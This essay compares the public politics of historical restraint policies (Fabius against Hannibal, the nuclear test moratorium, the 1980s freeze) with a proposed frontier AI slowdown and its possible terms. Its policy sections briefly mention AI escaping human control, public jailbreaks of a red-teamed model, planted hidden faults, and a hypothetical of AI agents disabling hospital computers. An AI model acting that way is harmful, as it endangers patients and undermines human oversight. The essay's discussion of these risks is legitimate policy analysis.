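Rome avoided battle with Hannibal for about a year, gave up the policy, and returned to it after one of the worst defeats in its history. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, resumed on a larger scale, and then signed a narrower ban that has lasted. The nuclear freeze of the 1980s never took effect, although about seven in ten Americans supported it. In all three cases, opponents argued that restraint toward a rival showed weakness. Supporters of the moratoriums on research and industry rarely had to answer that charge.

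### Fabius and Hannibal

In June 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal, who had already beaten the Romans that winter, ambushed another of their armies beside Lake Trasimene and killed about 15,000 men. Rome made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator, an emergency office with almost unlimited powers that lasted six months at most. Livy reports in *Ab Urbe Condita, Book 22* that the people's assembly made the appointment itself, which it had never done before, because the surviving consul was away.

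The Greek historian Polybius, whose account is on the website LacusCurtius, writes that Fabius refused to fight a pitched battle because Hannibal's soldiers had trained for war since their youth, kept winning and had better cavalry. But they were far from home with limited numbers, while Rome had plenty of food and men. So Fabius kept to high ground, shadowed the enemy, and killed or captured soldiers who strayed from camp to find food. These small successes also restored his own troops' confidence.

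Italian farmers suffered much of the damage from Fabius's policy of delay. Hannibal plundered the plain around Capua, among the richest in Italy, expecting that Fabius would either come down and fight or show Rome's allies that he couldn't protect them. Fabius stayed in the hills. Plutarch writes in *Life of Fabius Maximus* that Fabius's deputy, Marcus Minucius, mocked him for arranging "beautiful theatres" from which the army could watch Italy burn.

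Fabius then had his best chance of victory when he blocked the pass through which Hannibal planned to leave. Hannibal's men tied burning wood to the horns of about 2,000 oxen and drove them up a hillside at night. The Roman guards took the lights for an army and left the pass, and Hannibal marched out with his plunder. Hannibal also spared Fabius's fields while burning everything around them, which made the Romans more hostile to their dictator.

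While Fabius was in Rome for religious duties, Minucius disobeyed his orders and won a minor engagement. An exaggerated report reached the city, and Metilius, a tribune related to Minucius, accused Fabius of treason. The people voted to give Minucius equal command, and the two men divided the army. Hannibal soon lured Minucius into an ambush, and Fabius rescued him. Minucius then put himself back under Fabius's orders.

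Fabius's term ended soon afterwards, but Roman commanders continued to avoid major battles into 216 BC. Then Hannibal seized a supply depot at Cannae. The commanders warned Rome that the enemy was pillaging the country and the allies were wavering, and the Senate decided to fight. It sent about 86,000 men, including allies. Hannibal surrounded them and, by Plutarch's count, killed 50,000. Capua and much of southern Italy changed sides.

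Romans now praised Fabius's delay as foresight, though they had earlier called it cowardice, and they returned to his methods. They also kept attacking Hannibal under another general, Marcellus, while Fabius wore him down. Romans called Marcellus their sword and Fabius their shield. Hannibal stayed in Italy until 203 BC, and Rome won the war by invading Africa, a plan Fabius had opposed. His delay probably saved Rome from losing, but Rome also needed other generals' attacks to win.

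The ancient writers admire Fabius, and all of them knew how the war had ended. Polybius drew on a history by one of Fabius's relatives. He was also close to a grandson of Aemilius Paullus, the cautious consul who died at Cannae, which may help explain his favorable portrayal of Paullus. Plutarch, writing some three centuries after the battle, blames the defeat on the other consul, Varro, whom he presents as a reckless flatterer of the people. But Polybius records that the Senate had chosen to fight. Polybius also claims that Fabius soon forced everyone to admit his wisdom, yet in Polybius's own account the people later gave Minucius equal power.

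No account survives from the Romans who voted for Minucius. They had seen Hannibal burn farms and escape from a trap, and then heard that the one commander who attacked him had won. Given what they knew, their vote was more reasonable than Plutarch makes it look.

### How the nuclear test moratorium began

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954, radioactive fallout from an American bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Fallout made the arms race dangerous to people in peacetime, including citizens of the countries doing the testing.

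President Eisenhower wanted to halt nuclear tests partly to protect America's reputation. He complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His advisers disagreed about which side a halt would help. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the US had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. But in March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the US to lead in nearly every size of weapon by the end of the year, and concluded that a ban would leave the US with important advantages.

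At the end of that month the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests. This put Eisenhower under pressure from abroad and, to a lesser extent, at home. Akalovsky, an American negotiator, remembered big demonstrations in England and smaller ones in the US (ADST 2016).

In the summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. All three nuclear powers then hurried through a last series of tests, and the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November before it stopped.

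### Three years without binding terms

The nuclear testing moratorium was a set of separate promises, with no inspectors and no penalty for breaking them. Time reported when the halt began that the US and Britain had promised to stop testing for one year, provided the Soviet Union set off no explosion their monitors could detect. In 1959 they extended the promise to the end of December, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until somebody else did. Eisenhower then declared the US free to resume testing after giving notice, but he did not resume. For the last 20 months of the moratorium, each side had a strong reason not to test, mainly because the first to do so would be blamed.

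Negotiators in Geneva were trying to replace these promises with a treaty. Their main difficulty was underground testing, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The US wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over each visit.

A scientific mistake made a nuclear test ban look harder to verify than it was. In January 1959 American officials announced that new data showed many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet negotiators called the announcement a diversion. The Americans had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

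In spring 1960 the two sides agreed on the outline of a partial ban combined with a moratorium on small underground tests. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hope of an agreement at that month's summit disappeared.

### Why testing resumed

By 1961 many American officials wanted to resume nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department believed the moratorium delayed new weapons and endangered national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, were more reluctant. Kennedy's advisers feared the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground.

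The public agreed with the military. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* cites a July 1961 Gallup poll in which Americans approved of testing by two to one, even though the Soviet Union was still, as far as anyone could show, keeping its promise not to test. The poll came a few weeks after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had threatened war over Berlin, which probably made restraint less attractive. Without results for the same question from an earlier year, it is unclear how much support the moratorium had lost.

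Khrushchev was under pressure from his military, and the Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest in history. Such a series takes time to prepare, so preparations had almost certainly begun during the moratorium. The US resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, in the 16 months after the moratorium ended. From 1953 to 1958 the three nuclear powers averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. At that rate they would have carried out about 110 tests during the 34-month moratorium and about 50 in the 16 months after it. The actual total for those 16 months was at least 150 above that 50, more than enough to replace the 110 missed tests. This comparison is rough because the later total includes underground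 tests, and the Berlin crisis might have led to more testing anyway. But the moratorium seems only to have postponed most of the tests it stopped.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to the 1963 treaty

In October 1962 the US discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The crisis revived public fear and persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to reopen talks on a test ban. Inspections were still the obstacle. American officials had considered eight to ten a year enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

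Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War in a speech in June 1963, and Soviet newspapers printed the whole text. The next month, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a nuclear test ban in 12 days. They avoided the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

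Kennedy still had to win over a fearful public and a divided Senate, according to the JFK Library. The Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it, but they backed it on conditions that included better monitoring and continued underground testing. Burr and Montford report that the treaty had wide public approval by the time the Senate approved it in September, by 80 votes to 19. They credit years of campaigning by anti-nuclear activists as well as Kennedy's efforts.

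The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign the treaty and continued atmospheric testing, China until 1980. Underground tests became routine, and some released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The treaty was a success for public health but did little to slow the arms race. By ending most fallout, it also removed the main reason ordinary people cared about testing.

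Unlike the moratorium, the treaty lasted, partly because it required less of both governments. Each could detect large atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, and neither military had to stop developing weapons.

### Forsberg's single demand

Randall Forsberg, who later started the nuclear freeze campaign, first learned about the test-ban talks while working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to a book chapter published by Macmillan, she read that the talks had failed because the US insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union on three, and she wondered why the two countries hadn't compromised on five.

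In 1979, several American peace groups wanted the US to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg, by then a disarmament researcher, persuaded them to ask both superpowers to stop together, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, after which deep cuts could follow.

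The demand for a nuclear freeze was as simple as the one Irreplaceable later modelled on it. Because the freeze would be mutual, supporters could answer anyone who accused them of disarming in front of an enemy. An organiser interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalled that activists switched from "moratorium" to "freeze" because it was a better term.

The nuclear freeze campaign had its first test in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to build up the military, won the presidency on the same day. The historian Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried, so a lot of voters must have supported both.

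### The rally and the ballots of 1982

Reagan's arms build-up, and his officials' talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war, frightened many Americans into joining the nuclear freeze campaign. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn voters in ten states considered freeze measures and approved them in all but Arizona. About 18 million people voted on the freeze and 60% supported it, according to the campaign group Nukewatch.

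New Jersey approved its measure with 66% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but California's passed by only 52.3% to 47.7%. None of the measures could bind the federal government. Voters also had little reason to expect a personal cost. California's official summary described a freeze that both sides could verify and estimated no direct effect on state or local budgets, and the New Jersey question proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and services.

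Polls showed even broader support for the freeze. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as six polls the year before. Among people with an opinion, 78% were in favour, compared with 60% of those who voted on the measures in 1982. Those voters were not a sample of the whole country, but the gap suggests that a campaign in which the president argued against the freeze reduced its lead but did not eliminate it.

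Many supporters of a nuclear freeze had thought little about the subject. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. The sociologist David Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that it is easy to avoid thinking about nuclear weapons.

### How Reagan answered the freeze

Reagan first attacked the freeze as dangerous. He said it would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail" and claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the campaign, and support for the freeze did not fall in the polls.

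White House staff had also been planning a subtler response. In an April 1982 memo, Red Cavaney advised against deriding the freeze's supporters, since many had moral reasons. Another aide argued that the administration should adopt the language of a freeze to win over some of the movement. That month Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He presented his own arms reduction talks as a better way to achieve what the protesters wanted.

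The administration also looked for ways to divide the campaign's supporters. Catholic bishops opposed much of Reagan's nuclear policy but agreed with him about abortion. An anonymous memo that circulated in the administration in December 1982 proposed emphasising abortion to weaken the bishops' influence on the freeze. The campaign was strong because its support was broad, but this also meant that many supporters agreed with the president on other subjects.

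In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build a shield against nuclear missiles. People who feared nuclear war could now support a proposal that promised safety without requiring trust in the Soviet Union. Nobody knew how to build such a shield, but the plan gave Reagan something more hopeful to defend than an endless arms race.

### A House victory and a lost election

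The campaign had only limited success in Congress. The House narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in 1982, after what Facing South (1982) called heavy lobbying from Reagan. The elections that November helped a little. CBS found that 55% of new House members favoured a freeze, compared with 49% of sitting members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982).

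In May 1983 the House passed a resolution by 278 votes to 149. Maar argues that politicians had already weakened the idea through compromises, and even the original version would only have urged the president to negotiate. The Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution.

The Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states with about 59% of the vote. If voters had the same views as the people polled in 1983, 72% of whom supported a freeze, at least 31% of voters supported a freeze and still voted for Reagan (72 + 59 − 100). They might have cared more about the recovering economy, or believed that Reagan's arms talks would make a freeze unnecessary.

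### Did the freeze campaign fail?

The nuclear freeze campaign failed to achieve what it demanded. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, Reagan kept building weapons, and the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987 after the media had lost interest.

Maar instead thinks the campaign spread its ideas so widely that moderate politicians could win elections with watered-down versions of them, and that the Strategic Defense Initiative then took away the campaign's momentum. In his words, the campaign became "the victim of its own successes". The White House memos are good evidence that Reagan's staff wanted to absorb the movement, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, because although the campaign lost attention and urgency, support for a freeze in the polls was as high in 1983 as in 1982.

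Wittner makes the strongest claim for the campaign, arguing that it pushed Reagan towards arms control. He cites a conversation in autumn 1983 in which Reagan told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Western disarmament activists also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and met them often. By the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons and were reducing their arsenals.

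The nuclear freeze campaign very probably changed what Reagan said. He began to declare nuclear war unwinnable soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, while his aides were writing to each other about how to respond. It is harder to credit the campaign with the later treaties. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles resembled an offer Reagan had made in 1981, when most observers doubted he was serious. Some historians think he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, and Gorbachev had economic reasons to reduce military spending.

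Wittner also judges the campaign partly by results that came years after it had faded, under a Soviet leader nobody could have predicted in 1980. Most likely, the campaign made it politically easier for Reagan to negotiate, and he needed Gorbachev to reach an agreement. Even on that view, public pressure had an effect that the 1984 election result does not show.

### Whose side was time on?

Arguments about restraint in these cases were often about which side would gain from waiting. Fabius could delay without Hannibal's consent because Rome could raise more men. Before the test moratorium, Bethe and Strauss both wanted to protect an American lead but disagreed about whether a halt would do it. Supporters of the freeze thought the superpowers were about equal, so both could safely stop. Reagan replied that a freeze would remove the Soviet Union's reason to negotiate.

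The drawbacks of restraint were easier to see than its benefits, as with an AI slowdown. Restraint regained support in Rome after Cannae and in the US after the Soviet tests and the Cuban missile crisis, when people saw the danger. The freeze campaign had no comparable shock. Nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in November 1983, but Reagan still won easily a year later.

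The source of the danger differed in each case. Hannibal was the danger, and Fabius used delay to defeat him. Nuclear tests harmed the testing country's own citizens, so a government had some reason to stop even if its rival didn't. The freeze was meant to prevent a war that neither country could expect to survive unharmed, which made a mutual limit attractive but did not make either side trust the other.

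How easily people could abandon the policy also mattered. A single vote in Rome gave an impatient general equal command, and a Soviet decision ended the test moratorium within days. The 1963 treaty requires a country to give three months' notice before withdrawing, and the superpowers kept to the treaty through Vietnam, Afghanistan and Reagan's build-up. But the treaty was also narrow, easier to verify and acceptable to both militaries, so its survival can't show how much the legal commitment mattered by itself. It still allowed underground tests, which were harder to verify, much like research inside an AI company.

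## What terms would help a slowdown keep its support?

A slowdown would probably keep its support longest if it left existing AI products alone, applied to every leading company, had a review date and stated conditions for ending, and could be abandoned only by a deliberate decision. Nobody has tried such terms on frontier AI, so the evidence comes from other policies and from reasoning about incentives. The terms also conflict. A narrow rule annoys fewer people but slows AI less, and a rule that politicians can't easily abandon is hard to correct.

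### Restricting as little as possible

In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach. A ban on larger training runs takes nothing away from a teacher or an accountant who already uses AI. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would also stop hospitals and companies from fine-tuning large models, so complaints would probably begin in its first week. Exempting small amounts of further training and all repairs to faulty models would avoid most of these complaints.

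A narrow rule is also easier to defend if the danger turns out to be small. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend "low-regret" preparations for a slowdown, which would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. They think advances in AI could bring enormous benefits.

The drawback is that companies can keep developing AI in ways the rule doesn't cover. A cap on the computing power used in training would still let them improve their data and methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a cap on computing power might stay popular partly because it did little to slow development.

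### A date or a test?

With a fixed end date, everyone knows how long the sacrifice will last, but the date may arrive before researchers have solved the problem. An open-ended pause avoids that, but opponents can say it will never end, and people who want a permanent ban have a reason to keep raising the requirements for ending the pause.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper presented at a workshop in July, Finke (2026) imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI model, and asks when they should raise the cap. Finke favours such an agreement.

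The terms that would help depend on why governments signed a slowdown treaty. They might fear AI systems that escape human control, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence, or mass unemployment. Better methods of controlling AI could justify ending a treaty meant to prevent loss of control, but they would not help people who had supported it to protect their jobs.

Past agreements offer little help in wording a test of success that would end a slowdown. Finke reviews major arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none includes such a test. Most simply explain how a country may leave.

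He rates seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap. The criterion he considers most important is accuracy, which means that the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen. Sovereignty, or how much freedom governments keep, ranks second, followed by how easily governments can verify that the condition has been met, and then precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
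|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A test that governments agree later | No rating | High | No rating | Medium |

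The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems too high, since Finke doubts that a safe record under the cap would show that development without the cap was safe.

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke rates as highly accurate. But experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. He expects that a survey of American and Chinese specialists would now produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority".

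He describes three kinds of technical evidence that governments might require, each with a serious problem:

- **Mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms.** Many developers treat this as unachievable.
- **Resistance to attack.** In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.
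- **A full account of the concepts behind a model's answers.** Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether such an account is complete.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap first and choosing the test later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any test would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

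This is a sensible way to begin without expert agreement, but it leaves a lot of power with any country that prefers what happens if no test is approved. Because the agreement ends after five years unless governments renew it, a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed test until it expired. If the agreement instead continued until everyone approved a test, a country that wanted a permanent ban could keep it in force by rejecting every test. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories might be enough, though the others would then have less reason to join.

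### Milestones that people can see

Published milestones could give supporters progress to point to during the delay. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross a common limit until they reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested measuring the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic version of this scale, its models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 recently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

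The proposal lacks the details that would make it binding. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he didn't specify how to measure success or who would verify it.

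Perplexity alone would also be a poor basis for a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the score doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, according to Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have captured little of the progress in between, when models learned to reason step by step.

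Companies that want to resume development will try to satisfy the wording of any milestone, whether or not that makes AI safer. Easy milestones are reassuring but may not mean much. Anthropic's repair of 18,000 internal security problems, for example, was useful, but it doesn't show whether the next model will be safe. A harder milestone would be more informative, but if researchers missed it, supporters would want more time and opponents would say the time had been wasted.

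### Outside checks

Independent inspectors could make a slowdown more believable to people who distrust both the companies and the government. For example, inspectors working inside a company could confirm that it had stopped a training run, so that nobody had to rely on the company's announcement.

Judging whether a model is safe is harder than checking whether a company is obeying a limit. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine a particular model's future dangers. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Inspectors are therefore probably more useful for enforcing a limit than for deciding when it should end.

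To keep supporting a slowdown, the public also needs to see enough of the evidence. When METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, Anthropic withheld much of the supporting data for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. Inspectors could publish their methods and conclusions without revealing trade secrets, but sceptics would still have to trust them about the unpublished data.

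### Equal burdens

Companies have less reason to fight a limit that also binds their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the company's September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

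A uniform rule would burden some companies more than others. A cap on training compute would hurt a company that had just bought a vast number of chips more than one whose advantage was better methods. Regulators could give each company a different limit, but then every company would lobby for an exception.

Binding all companies equally would also give them a common interest in weakening the rule. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. In a later essay, Amodei asks for much stronger powers. Anthropic's response to a bill containing those powers would be better evidence of its position than either document.

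### Help for those who lose

Governments can reduce opposition by compensating some of the people a policy hurts. The political scientist Paul Pierson studied welfare cuts in Britain under Margaret Thatcher and in the United States under Ronald Reagan. According to a review of his book from the Independent Institute, a think tank, both governments obscured or delayed the losses, divided the recipients, and kept paying those with the most public support. Because a slowdown depends on public trust, compensating people would suit it better than hiding their losses.

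Governments could pay for medical researchers to make more use of existing models, or lend computing power to universities and start-ups. This might soften the objection that delay would lead to deaths, but it couldn't compensate patients who died before a treatment arrived. Paying AI companies for their losses would be expensive and probably unpopular. It would be cheaper to let them use their chips to serve customers and do safety research.

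### Why some rules are hard to abandon

A government's promise is credible if people expect the government to keep it even when tempted to break it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain and says it won't protect houses there. If people expect it to relent once enough of them have moved in, they will build anyway, and the government will then have to protect them.

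An AI slowdown could fail in the same way. If companies expected Congress to lift a limit as soon as China caught up, they would keep buying chips and preparing larger training runs. Those chips would sit idle, making the limit more expensive and increasing the pressure to lift it. If companies expected the limit to last, they would spend less on these preparations, and there would be less pressure to end it.

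Voluntary measures are weak commitments because they are easy to abandon. Amodei describes Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. A law is harder to abandon, especially if ending it early requires a new vote, published reasons and a notice period. But governments can use exit clauses for reasons the drafters didn't intend. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause for "extraordinary events", citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile states.

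Policies can also become entrenched by changing who has an interest in them, which political scientists call policy feedback. Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies give people resources and incentives to act politically, as well as information that affects how they understand an issue. American pensions, for example, gave retired people money to defend and a reason to organise. An agency that regulates AI could similarly gain expert staff and allies among auditors and safety researchers. EconoFact notes that US states that had built the capacity to regulate carbon emissions were later more open to stronger climate policies.

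But entrenchment is far from automatic. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing about Barack Obama's health and banking reforms, call the power of reforms to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". The political scientist Grace Skogstad found that European support for biofuels at first united farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Some of them turned against it as the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the European Union cut back its support.

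A slowdown would start at a disadvantage because the losses would fall on a few rich companies that could easily organise against it. A short limit would also give its defenders little time to organise, and few people would build a career around a rule due to expire in a year. A permanent agency could outlast a temporary limit, but its staff and the auditors it paid might have an interest in exaggerating the danger.

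### A twelve-month limit in practice

Suppose that in January the US and its allies impose a twelve-month ban on training runs larger than any so far. Existing models stay on sale, and companies may fine-tune and repair them. Inspectors check every frontier company in these countries and publish the results, measured against three safety milestones. A government can leave early only after giving four months' notice and explaining why. In December the cap starts rising in stages unless legislatures vote for a six-month extension. China has not joined and is seven months behind, the gap Finke assumes.

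If nothing goes wrong in the first half of the year, this is probably when the cap's narrow scope helps most, because few people notice any inconvenience. People became less willing to comply with the more demanding pandemic restrictions, which is some evidence for this. Companies still release new models because their methods are improving, so opponents can call the cap pointless. If inspectors plant hidden faults in a model and researchers find them using a new technique, supporters have a result to show. It is unclear whether many voters would hear about it or care.

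In July a Chinese company releases a model close to the best American one. This should not be a surprise. At the invented growth rates in the earlier overhang example, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year in China but only threefold under the cap, because only methods improve. On a logarithmic scale, the capped companies advance at

log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44

of the normal speed. China therefore gains about 0.56 months every month. The American lead falls from seven months to about three by the end of July, and almost disappears by the end of December. Restrictions on chip sales could slow China down and preserve more of the lead. Officials who published such a forecast in January could say in July that events were going as expected, though it is conjecture that this would calm anybody.

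The notice period is more useful at this point. A government that gives notice on 1 August can't leave until 1 December, a month before the cap is due to rise anyway. Finke chose four months for his five-year agreement because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and he wanted members to have time to respond before an outsider could build one and overtake them. In a twelve-month limit, the same notice period makes leaving early almost pointless. That protects the limit from panic, but it could be dangerous if the Chinese advance were a real emergency. Equal burdens no longer help much, because the rival that matters is outside the rules and the American companies can lobby together for repeal.

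If AI agents running on an existing American model disabled hospital computers in several cities in October, many voters would probably want an extension. Support for restrictions has often recovered when people saw a danger, as it did during Britain's third lockdown. But opponents could point out that the cap had not covered the model responsible. If the model were Chinese, the attack might strengthen the case for racing. We can only guess which argument would win.

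Inspectors would help most after an attack if they already had access to the model and could establish the cause quickly. The rules should require a review after a serious incident but not extend the limit automatically. Finke warns that if incidents kept a limit in place, someone who wanted the limit to continue could deliberately cause an incident. An automatic extension would also give companies a reason to hide incidents.

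By the December deadline, researchers have met two of the three milestones, and legislatures have to decide whether the missing one is worth another six months. The extension would hurt American companies more than the first six months did, because their lead is gone. At the same growth rates, it would leave them about three months behind China by the following summer. An extension that China joined would avoid that, so negotiating with China might be the most valuable use of the first year.
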